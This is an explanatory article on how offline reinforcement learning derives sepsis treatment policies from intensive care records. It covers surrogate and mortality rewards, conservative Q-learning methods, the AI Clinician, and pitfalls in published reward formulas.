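# Surrogate outcomes as rewards in offline reinforcement learning for treatment policies

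## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward, a numerical score, over a sequence of decisions. In medicine, this rule is called a treatment policy, and it maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment or dose. Letting an algorithm experiment with doses on very sick patients would be unacceptable, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which computes the policy from the records of patients whom clinicians have already treated. The designer must choose the reward. Survival is the obvious choice, but it is observed late and only once per patient, so many studies reward changes in laboratory values, vital signs or severity scores. A policy can improve those measurements without helping the patient, and much of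 the work of designing and judging rewards addresses this problem.

The most studied case is sepsis in intensive care, where the body's response to an infection causes life-threatening damage to its own organs. Blood pressure often falls and the tissues receive too little oxygen. Besides treating the infection, clinicians support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they traditionally set a target for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat), usually above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they bring no further improvement, and start vasopressors if the shock persists. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026)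 notes that fluids may restore blood flow while overloading the patient. Vasopressors carry their own risks, and each dose changes the situation in which the clinician chooses the next one. Practice also varies widely, so the records contain similar patients who received different treatments, which is necessary for learning a policy from them.

### States, actions, rewards and values

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) models treatment as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for decisions in sequence. At each time step, the patient's state is a list of 48 numbers, such as age, heart rate, creatinine and blood pressure. The clinician takes an action, which is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The patient then moves to a new state, and the algorithm receives a reward for that step. "Markov" means that the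 current state is assumed to contain everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next, which is at best an approximation for an intensive care patient.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy from then on. If the algorithm had the correct Q-values for the best possible policy, it could choose a treatment simply by picking the dose with the highest Q-value in the patient's current state.

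The algorithm estimates these values with the Bellman update. For every recorded step, consisting of a state *s*, a dose *a*, a reward *r* and a next state *s′*, it moves its current estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of a dose is the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the best dose available in the next state. That next value is also an estimate, so the algorithm has to pass over the records many times. With each pass, the outcome of a stay affects the estimated values of earlier decisions.

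The discount factor, γ, largely determines whether survival influences early treatment decisions. Suppose the only reward is 100 points for survival, received 17 steps after a decision. With γ = 0.99, the decision gets credit for about 84 of those points. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses γ = 0.7 for sepsis to emphasise short-term effects, which reduces the credit to about 0.2 points.

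### True outcomes and surrogates

A reward can be based on a true outcome or a surrogate, a distinction that comes from clinical trials. A true outcome, which trialists call a clinical endpoint, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate is a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of the true outcome, because a treatment that changes the surrogate is expected to change the true outcome accordingly. Correlation alone does not justify that expectation. Cholesterol correlates with heart disease, but a trial showing that a drug lowers cholesterol does not show that the drug prevents deaths. Reinforcement learning researchers often use "surrogate" more loosely, for any convenient indicator of how ill the patient is.

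Three surrogates recur in the sepsis work. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. Blood lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Clinicians already use mean arterial pressure to guide treatment at the bedside, and it is the measure that vasopressors change most directly.

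*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that short-term rewards are usually based on severity scores and long-term rewards on final results such as survival. A reward given at each time step is called intermediate, a single reward at the end of the episode is called terminal, and a sum of the two is called composite. Raghu and colleagues used a composite reward. Its intermediate terms penalised high or rising SOFA scores and rising lactate, and its terminal term was +15 for survival and −15 for death.

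### The usual sepsis set-up

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, point out that the literature on sepsis treatment has consistently reused the same data and the same definition of the decision process. The data come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an open database of anonymised records from intensive care stays in Boston. Researchers select adults who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, meaning a suspected infection together with a SOFA score of at least 2, and extract the period from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divide this period into 4-hour steps, so an episode has at most 18 steps. When a variable has several readings within a step, they average or sum them, depending on the variable.

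The actions form a 5-by-5 grid of doses of the two treatments. For each treatment, bin 0 means no drug, and the other four bins are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in the data. The bins below come from the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*.

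| Bin | Intravenous fluid (mL in 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The grid keeps the number of possible actions down to 25, but it groups different doses together. The top fluid bin has no upper limit, so a recommendation of that bin could mean 600 mL or three litres. To get a specific dose, Komorowski and colleagues interpreted each recommendation as the median dose of its bin.

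Studies that share this setup differ in the details. Raghu and colleagues had 17,898 patients and 48 variables. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports 19,611 patients and 44 variables from the same database, while *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV and has 7,501 patients and 46 variables. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* keeps the two drugs but uses a 3 by 3 grid of doses. Two studies of "the MIMIC sepsis task" may therefore differ in their patients and permitted doses, apart from any difference in their rewards.

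The 4-hour step has drawn the most criticism, since a patient in shock can deteriorate and recover within four hours. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the step was "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise with the available data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) ran the same procedure with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The ranking of step lengths changed with the learning set-up, but the best and most stable policies overall came from the 1-hour and 2-hour steps. Step length matters particularly for surrogates because it sets the interval over which a change in lactate is treated as the effect of a dose.

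### Doses that clinicians rarely gave

The Bellman update is prone to overestimating values when a policy is learned from records alone. Its target uses the highest estimated value among all 25 doses in the next state, including doses that clinicians hardly ever gave to such patients. The neural network has little or no data on these doses, so it extrapolates from other states and doses, and some of its estimates come out too high and others too low. Taking the maximum favors the estimates that are too high, and the update then copies the error into the value of the preceding state.

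Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values an algorithm can assign to actions missing from its data. An algorithm that can act corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting a worse result than it predicted. An offline algorithm can't try the action, so the overestimate goes uncorrected. In one of their experiments, two copies of an algorithm trained on identical data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the data came from an expert controller, and the algorithm soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it had overestimated.

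Something similar seems to have happened with sepsis. Physicians give high doses of vasopressors to the few patients with SOFA scores above 15. Raghu and colleagues found that their policy differed from physicians' practice for this group. They attributed the difference to the shortage of data and suggested that clinicians should perhaps not rely on the model for such patients.

Researchers have responded with conservative methods, which keep the learned policy close to recorded practice. Without this constraint, a policy that only maximises value drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. The policy cannot simply imitate clinicians either, because it would then ignore outcomes. Three methods appear repeatedly in the medical studies.

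Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from the same paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, limits which actions the algorithm can choose. A separate model, trained on the records, proposes actions similar to those recorded for a given state, and the algorithm picks the highest-valued one. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for discrete actions, which suits a dose grid. In effect, this version chooses the highest-valued dose only from those that clinicians gave reasonably often in that state.

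Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but changes the actions' estimated values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a two-part penalty to the training objective. The first part lowers the highest Q-values in each state, and the second raises the Q-values of actions in the data. If a dose is missing from the data and its value is inflated, only the first part applies. A penalty that only lowers values causes excessive underestimation, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and the second part reduces this problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers only the return defined by the designer's reward. If the reward is a fall in lactate, CQL gives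 a cautious estimate of how far lactate will fall but no bound on mortality.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced, avoids the question by never evaluating an action outside the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks it into three parts:

1. The algorithm estimates a value for each state from the recorded actions alone, by a lopsided regression. At a typical setting, errors count with weight 0.7 where a recorded action is better than the estimate and 0.3 where it is worse, so the estimate settles above the average recorded action.
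2. It uses this state value in the Bellman target, in place of the maximum over all actions.
3. It derives the policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than the estimate.

*medR* uses BCQ for sepsis and mechanical ventilation, where the actions are discrete, and IQL for kidney replacement therapy, where the dose is continuous.

*A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) added CQL to the network and reward used by Raghu and colleagues. Among patients with SOFA scores above 15, the new policy recommended high vasopressor doses, much as physicians do. This is decent evidence that the earlier policy departed from physicians' practice because it had little data on such patients, not because it had found a better treatment. It does not show that the new policy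 would save lives, and Kaushik and colleagues left a quantitative evaluation to future work.

Staying near the records also doesn't correct for the fact that clinicians treat sicker patients more aggressively. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because high doses are associated with death in the data. The algorithm could in principle account for this if the recorded variables captured everything the clinician saw. Spear and colleagues applied a standard check from causal inference to the sepsis task, testing whether reweighting the records makes patients on different treatments comparable. They concluded that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is inadequate for sequences this long, and that the studies can't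 be called statistically robust in either case.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2018, before most of these methods existed, and researchers still compare later work with it. Komorowski and colleagues built it from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions, using 80% to train candidate models and the rest to choose among them. They then tested it on data from a separate database, eRI, using 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States.

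The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort all the patient measurements into 750 groups, each treated as one state, and added two states for death and discharge. They counted how often each dose led from one state to another, turned the counts into probabilities, and solved the resulting decision process for the policy with the highest expected return. As a safeguard, they excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times, a simple forerunner of the conservative methods. None of these steps used a neural network. According to the 2019 reply, clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it less often.

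Each episode ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Without discounting, a policy under which 80% of patients survive has an average return of 60. Komorowski and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. In 2019 they wrote that they chose survival over short-term targets such as blood pressure because it "is what matters to patients". The eRI data did not include survival at 90 days, so the test on those data used death in hospital.

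Their central claim was that the AI policy had, on average, a reliably higher value than that of clinicians. In the eRI data, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for clinicians. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and it rose as the doses diverged in either direction. This association may not be causal, since patients whose doctors departed far from the recommendations may have been harder to treat in the first place.

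No clinician had treated patients using the new policy, so Komorowski and colleagues could only estimate its results from what happened to patients under other decisions, a procedure called off-policy evaluation. In their 2018 article, they called for prospective trials before any clinical use. In March 2019, replying to critics' safety concerns, they described the system as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

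## Choosing the outcome, and why mortality alone is hard to learn from

Before writing a reward, the designer must decide which true outcome the policy should improve and over what period. Most studies choose death. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, for example, uses death in hospital and calls mortality "a definitive measure of success", since the purpose of intensive care is to save lives. Death is unambiguous, and hospital records usually include it. The period is harder to choose, and researchers have used periods from two days to three months.

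### How long to follow the patient

Papers count deaths over different periods. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) rewards a sepsis policy according to whether the patient dies within 48 hours of the final step. *medR* compares its reward with others based on death before discharge from intensive care. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) count deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The AI Clinician used deaths within 90 days of admission.

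How much the choice matters depends on the patients and the health system. In *Sample size implications of mortality definitions in sepsis*, Govindan, Prescott and colleagues (2018) compared definitions of 90-day mortality among 30,691 patients with sepsis in US veterans' hospitals. In *Landmark survival as an end-point for trials in critically ill patients*, Taori, Ho and colleagues (2009) followed 111 patients with sepsis from an intensive care unit in Perth, Australia. The table also includes two trials that Govindan and colleagues cite: CHEST, which compared fluids in intensive care, and CATS, which compared drugs for septic shock.

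| Patients | Died in intensive care | Died in hospital | Died anywhere within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans with sepsis | – | 13.4% | 26.4% |
| Those veterans who needed a ventilator in intensive care | – | 36.0% | 46.2% |
| Perth sepsis patients | 21.6% | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| CHEST | 10.9% | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| CATS | – | 50.3% | 51.2% |

About half of the veterans who died within 90 days died after leaving hospital, while the two CATS figures are almost identical. Hospital mortality also depends on when hospitals discharge their patients. A hospital that moves dying patients to nursing homes early will record fewer deaths without saving more patients. Counting deaths within a fixed period avoids this problem, which is one reason *A risk prediction model based on immune-inflammatory-nutritional indicators for predicting 28-day mortality* used 28 days.

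But 28 days is short for sepsis. In the Perth cohort, 40 patients died within six months, 28 of them by day 28 and 37 by day 90, though these numbers are too small to give more than rough proportions. Taori and colleagues recommend at least 90 days. They found that the number of failed organs still predicted death at day 90, which suggests that deaths up to then still reflect the acute illness. Longer follow-up makes it harder to separate the effects of the illness from those of age and chronic disease.

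The main argument for a short period, made in *medR*, is that an algorithm can be held accountable only for outcomes within its "scope of control". If the designer penalises the algorithm for a death 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Perera and colleagues add that factors outside clinical care, such as socioeconomic status, influence 90-day mortality.

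Deaths that no dose could have prevented make it harder to estimate how doses rank, because they add variation that has nothing to do with treatment. They lower the estimated value of every dose alike, so on average they don't change the ranking. They bias it only if they are more common after some doses for reasons missing from the records.

On the other hand, a longer period captures more deaths, which can make a real effect easier to detect. Govindan and colleagues calculated that, to detect a 20% relative fall in mortality among the veterans, a trial would need 2,080 patients if it counted all deaths within 90 days and 4,796 if it counted only deaths in hospital. The 90-day figure assumes that the treatment prevents late deaths in the same proportion as early ones, and they concede that it is unclear whether a sepsis therapy works for that long. If the treatment prevented only deaths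 in hospital, the 90-day trial would need more than 8,000 patients. The better period therefore depends on how long the treatment's effects last.

Some evidence suggests that the harm from a resuscitation fluid can take more than a few days to appear. The 6S trial compared hydroxyethyl starch with Ringer's acetate, a salt solution, in patients with severe sepsis. *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products* reports the trial's 90-day mortality as 51% with starch and 43% with Ringer's acetate. An abstract in *ESICM LIVES 2016* describes a subgroup of 226 patients, in which 13 patients on starch and 11 on Ringer's acetate had died by day 2. A reward based only on deaths in the first two days would barely have distinguished the fluids. These figures don't show how many of the extra deaths came after discharge, so they are stronger evidence against a 48-hour reward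 period than against using hospital mortality.

Rewarding outcomes over a short period can also encourage harmful treatment. Romero-Hernández and Camara point out that an algorithm rewarded only for reducing pain during the stay could favour drugs associated with death after discharge. Similarly, a reward for leaving intensive care alive counts a patient who dies on the ward a week later as a success. In the Perth cohort, 11 of the 35 patients who died in hospital had already left intensive care. For sepsis, 90-day mortality is therefore the better choice where the database contains it. Hospital mortality is a reasonable substitute if discharge practices are similar across the hospitals in the data.

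### What survival leaves out

Any of these rewards treats all survivors alike, and a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death treats all deaths alike too. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that one survivor may recover fully while another leaves hospital with severe complications. Their scale has three grades of survival: good recovery, partial recovery with lasting illness or disability, and survival with little recovery. It also distinguishes between rapid deaths that better treatment might have prevented and deaths after a long and largely irreversible decline.

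The 6S trial shows that treatment can affect survivors too. *Quality of life and pruritus in patients with severe sepsis* reports that survivors who had received starch had lower scores on a standard questionnaire at long-term follow-up, including for vitality, mental health, social function and bodily pain. A reward based on 90-day mortality would reflect the extra deaths from starch but not this difference.

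Time on organ support also matters. In *IntelliLung*, a project on ventilator settings, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilator care because it also depends on the underlying disease and on other illnesses. Longer ventilation increases the risk of infection and lung injury and weakens the diaphragm through disuse, so getting a patient off the ventilator sooner can be a benefit even if it saves no lives. They reward ventilator-free days, a measure that combines survival with time off the ventilator.

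A reward based only on mortality also leaves out what the patient wanted. Some patients would refuse weeks of organ support for a small chance of surviving with severe disability, but a reward of −100 for death gives death after such a refusal the worst possible score. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support. For example, a team may stop vasopressors because the family and doctors have agreed to end treatment, and the patient dies within hours. If the dose records don't mark that decision, the algorithm can misread the death as caused by stopping the vasopressors. A designer can exclude such patients where the records identify them, but this changes the population to which the policy applies.

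There is no formula for weighing survival against disability or a patient's wishes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends documenting who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. For a mortality reward, this means explaining why survival alone was an adequate goal for the patients studied.

### One signal for many decisions

Survival is a difficult reward to learn from, even when it's the right goal. A sepsis episode contains up to 18 decisions with 4-hour steps, or 72 with the 1-hour steps that Sun and Tang also tested. When mortality is the only reward, the simplest form of the Bellman update carries the outcome back one decision per pass over the records, so it takes 18 passes to reach the first decision in an 18-decision episode.

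The outcome also doesn't identify which decisions helped (the credit assignment problem). A patient might receive far too much fluid on the first day, improve after a well-chosen vasopressor dose on the second, and survive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the harmful fluid gets nearly as much credit as the helpful dose, and the difference is due only to timing. With a 100-point final reward, dividing the same episode into 72 steps instead of 18 would reduce the first decision's credit from about 84 points to about 49, so a designer who shortens the steps must also reconsider the discount factor.

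The algorithm can correct these mistakes only by comparing many patients who were in similar states and received different doses. Nanayakkara (2022) accepts that a terminal reward makes sense clinically but notes that it requires a lot of data, while medical studies are limited to a fixed dataset. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), rewards for survival or death are simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on SOFA scores, but they make learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value more variable.

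### How many patients it takes

Survival also depends on many things besides treatment. *medR* points out that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. With enough patients, these other influences average out, and a standard sample-size calculation shows how many are needed.

Suppose that one dose leads to 30% mortality and another to 28%. For a single 4-hour decision, this would be a large effect. In 6S, the choice of fluid made a difference of 8 percentage points, and that choice applied to more than one dose. A randomised trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would need this many patients in each group:

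$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.28 \times 0.72]}{(0.30-0.28)^2} \approx 8{,}000$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and the square brackets contain the variances of the two outcomes. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of patients. *ICONIC study*, the protocol for a trial of oxygen targets, specifies 1,512 patients in total to detect a fall from 24% to 18%. The formula gives about 1,440 for the same fall, before allowing for dropouts.

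A typical sepsis cohort has some 20,000 patients. If clinicians had spread them evenly over the 25 doses at one decision, each dose would have 800 patients, a tenth of the number needed. Comparing two doses would then reliably detect only a mortality difference of about 6 percentage points or more.

Those 800 patients would also range from mildly ill to dying, so the algorithm needs to compare doses within states, of which the AI Clinician had 750. If all 20,000 patients stayed for the full 18 steps, the data would contain 360,000 steps, or 480 per state and about 19 for each dose in each state. Mortality estimated from 19 patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The algorithm makes the problem worse by picking the dose with the lowest estimated mortality. If all 25 doses in a state had the same true mortality of 30%, the lowest of the 25 estimates would be about 11% by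 chance alone.

This is only a rough guide. Neural networks pool information from similar states, and a policy that improves many decisions could have a larger combined effect than any single dose. But clinicians concentrate on a few doses, and several of the 19 steps may come from the same patient and share one outcome. Clinicians also didn't assign the doses at random, so more patients would reduce noise but not the bias from sicker patients receiving more treatment. Learning from mortality may still reveal large, consistent differences between treatments, but it is very unlikely to distinguish neighbouring doses in the grid.

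### The case for surrogates

Surrogates address each of these difficulties. If a hospital measures lactate at every step, a full episode provides up to 17 changes in lactate but only one mortality outcome. Each change comes soon after a particular dose, so the algorithm can more easily work out that dose's effect. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its intermediate reward as a "preliminary signal" of whether the treatment is likely to reduce mortality.

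The noise can also be much lower. Suppose a vasopressor dose raises mean arterial pressure by 5 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in pressure between patients. The same kind of calculation gives about 140 patients per group, compared with 8,000 for the mortality difference above. The smaller trial would show only that the dose raises blood pressure, so its value for learning depends on how well blood pressure stands in for survival.

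Clinicians also rely on surrogates. A doctor adjusting a vasopressor can't wait 90 days to find out whether the last change was right, so they use blood pressure, lactate and urine output as guides. Liu and colleagues added an intermediate reward for improvement in a mortality index to represent the clinician's short-term goal. The policy moved closer to clinicians' actions, which the researchers took as a sign that the reward was similar to what clinicians aim for. This is only modest support for the reward, because resembling current practice doesn't show that a policy helps patients.

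*medR* draws on earlier theoretical work to argue that, when data are limited, the best reward for training an algorithm need not be the measure people use to judge it. On this view, a designer who cares only about survival can still reward physiological improvement and use mortality to judge whether that reward was a good one. A surrogate that is slightly wrong but precise may produce a better policy than a correct outcome that is too noisy to learn from. This argument weakens as the database grows, because more patients reduce the random error in mortality estimates but do not correct a surrogate that rewards the wrong thing.

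## Writing a reward from laboratory values and severity scores

After choosing the surrogates, a designer has to combine them into one number per time step. The formula determines how much a fall in lactate counts relative to a failing kidney, and different weights can change which dose looks best. Many sepsis studies start from a formula that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017.

### The SOFA and lactate formula

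Raghu and colleagues compare a patient's SOFA score and lactate in one 4-hour step with the values in the next:

$$r_t = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0]\;-\;0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)\;-\;2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1}-\text{lactate}_t)$$

The three terms work as follows:

- The square bracket equals 1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, and 0 otherwise. A patient whose organ failure persists without changing therefore loses 0.025 points.
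- Each point of rise in SOFA costs 0.125 points, and each point of fall earns 0.125.
- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to the change in lactate when the change is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. Lactate can therefore add or subtract at most 2 points in a step.

Raghu and colleagues capped the lactate term because the largest changes in their data were far bigger than the average. They wanted the intermediate rewards to stay much smaller than the terminal reward for survival or death.

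A patient might start with a SOFA score of 8 and a lactate level of 4.0 mmol/L. Over the next three steps, the SOFA scores are 8, 6 and 7, and the lactate levels are 3.0, 2.0 and 2.5 mmol/L.

| Step | SOFA | Lactate (mmol/L) | From unchanged SOFA | From SOFA change | From lactate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 8 | 4.0 → 3.0 | −0.025 | 0 | +1.52 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 8 → 6 | 3.0 → 2.0 | 0 | +0.25 | +1.52 | +1.77 |
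| 3 | 6 → 7 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.92 | −1.05 |

The total is 2.22 points, of which lactate contributes 2.12. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate adds as much to the reward as an improvement of about 12 SOFA points, which is half the scale and equivalent to three organ systems going from complete failure to normal. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients, but they justify their choice by its overall size and give no clinical reason for this ratio. Whenever lactate changes noticeably, the reward depends mostly on lactate, with a small correction for SOFA.

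Raghu and colleagues' reward gives the same penalty per step to a patient whose SOFA score stays at 20 as to one whose score stays at 2, although they describe it as penalising high scores.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses different weights for a policy that recommends exact doses instead of bins. Its reward subtracts 0.1 times the current SOFA score at every step and one point for each point the score rises, and it keeps the coefficient of −2 for lactate. The same patient's three steps would then receive rewards of +0.72, +2.72 and −2.52. A fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate now counts as much as a change of about 1.5 SOFA points, instead of 12. The penalty in the third step is now more than three times the size of the first step's reward, whereas under the 2017 weights it was smaller than that reward.

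Printed reward formulas are not always reliable. Wang and colleagues print the lactate difference with the same time index twice, which would make it zero at every step. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the 2017 coefficients but prints the lactate coefficient in front of the SOFA change, which would give each SOFA point a weight of 2 instead of 0.125. Both look like typing errors, but someone who rebuilt the reward from the printed formula would train a different policy. Readers judging such a study should check the code if it is available.

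### Level or change

The 2017 formula mostly rewards changes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who studied heparin doses in patients with sepsis after abdominal surgery, use a version based only on changes, where the reward at each step is the current SOFA score minus the next one. Without discounting, the scores in between cancel out, and these rewards add up to the first score minus the last.

This total does not measure how quickly a patient recovers. Suppose two patients both go from a SOFA score of 10 to 4 over six steps, but one improves in the first step and the other stays at 10 until the last. Both earn 6 points, and discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the slower patient's reward only to 5.7. If the reward for each step were instead the negative of the SOFA score at the end of that step, the faster patient would get −24 and the slower one −54. Rewarding the level of the score is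 therefore the better choice if the designer wants to shorten the time a patient spends in organ failure.

Rewarding the level of a score at each step causes trouble when episodes differ in length. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues use for comparison is based on NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2), a score from 0 to 20 that hospital wards calculate from vital signs to detect deterioration. The reward at each step is minus the next NEWS2 score divided by 20. A patient who remains at 10 receives −0.5 per step, for a total of −1.5 if the patient dies after three steps and −9 if the patient survives all 18. With no penalty for death, the patient who dies early therefore gets the higher return. A reward that is always positive instead favors longer stays.

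Rewarding the change in a surrogate removes differences in how ill patients were to begin with, but it combines the measurement errors of two readings. If the surrogate fluctuates a lot between readings, much of the reward can be noise.

### Ranges, steps and caps

Lower lactate is better only until it reaches the normal range, below about 2 mmol/L. The 2017 formula also rewards decreases within that range. A fall from 2.0 to 1.0 earns the same 1.52 points as a fall from 5.0 to 4.0, although the patient benefits much less.

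Other measurements can be too high as well as too low. For these, *medR* uses a bell curve around a target value:

$$\text{score} = \exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{value}-\text{target}}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

Here σ sets how quickly the score falls as the measured value moves away from the target. If the target for mean arterial pressure were 75 mmHg and σ were 10 mmHg, pressures of 65 and 85 would both score 0.61, and 55 would score 0.14. A policy would then gain nothing by pushing blood pressure far above the target.

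*medR* uses an exponential curve for SOFA and urine output, where one direction is better. The SOFA score contributes 1 when it is zero and about 0.1 at 23, its maximum in the data. On such a curve, an improvement from 8 to 6 adds 0.10, about three times the 0.03 added by the same two-point improvement in a sicker patient, from 20 to 18. A designer who thinks that the sickest patients have the most to gain should use a different curve.

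Designers can easily specify a target range but enforce only one of its limits. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests algorithms on simulated patients, sets a target of 65 to 80 mmHg for acute low blood pressure, but its measure of safe time counts every pressure of 65 or more. One policy kept the test patients at an average of 81 mmHg, and the time they spent above 80 counted as safe. A reward with the same omission would not favor reducing an excessive vasopressor dose.

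SOFA is also a problematic reward because it changes only in whole points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with platelets, the blood cells that start clotting. Counts of 149 and 102 (in thousands per microlitre) both score 1, while a count of 99 scores 2. A fall from 149 to 102 therefore brings no penalty, but a further fall to 99 brings a penalty of a full point. With 4-hour steps, most effects of treatment are too small to cross a threshold, and a random fluctuation across one looks like a large effect.

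They replace the steps with smooth curves. On their curve for platelets, counts of 149, 102 and 99 score about 0, 0.94 and 0.99, so the fall from 149 to 102 now adds nearly a point and the fall from 102 to 99 adds 0.05. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) similarly smooths SOFA with logistic curves. Smoothing makes the reward more sensitive to small changes, but it keeps SOFA's relative weighting of the organ systems, so four points for the liver still count as much as four points for the lungs.

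Capping changes with tanh solves the problem of extreme values, but it makes the total reward depend on how a change is spread across steps. A fall in lactate of 4 mmol/L earns 2.0 points in one step but 6.1 points over four equal steps. Without the cap, a rise and an equal total fall would cancel, but with it they may not. If lactate rises by 3 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next three, it returns to its starting value, but the total reward is 2.6 points.

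Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, also cap the total reward for each episode. They train a language model to recommend doses. Its reward combines the 2017 formula, 15 points for survival or −15 for death, and a 10-point penalty for breaking sepsis guidelines. They multiply the total by 0.1 and limit the result to between −2 and 2. The cap stabilises training, but all episodes beyond the same limit receive the same reward. The total for a survivor whose lactate falls by 1 mmol/L in each of four steps is already above the upper limit, so further improvement does not raise the reward. An episode with a death and a guideline breach is below the lower limit, so further deterioration does not reduce the reward.

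### Treatments that affect the score directly

A surrogate should change because the patient's condition has changed, but SOFA also changes because of the treatment. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation, while a patient on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, gets 3 or 4, depending on the dose. As *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* notes, a reward based on SOFA therefore depends on the action as well as its result.

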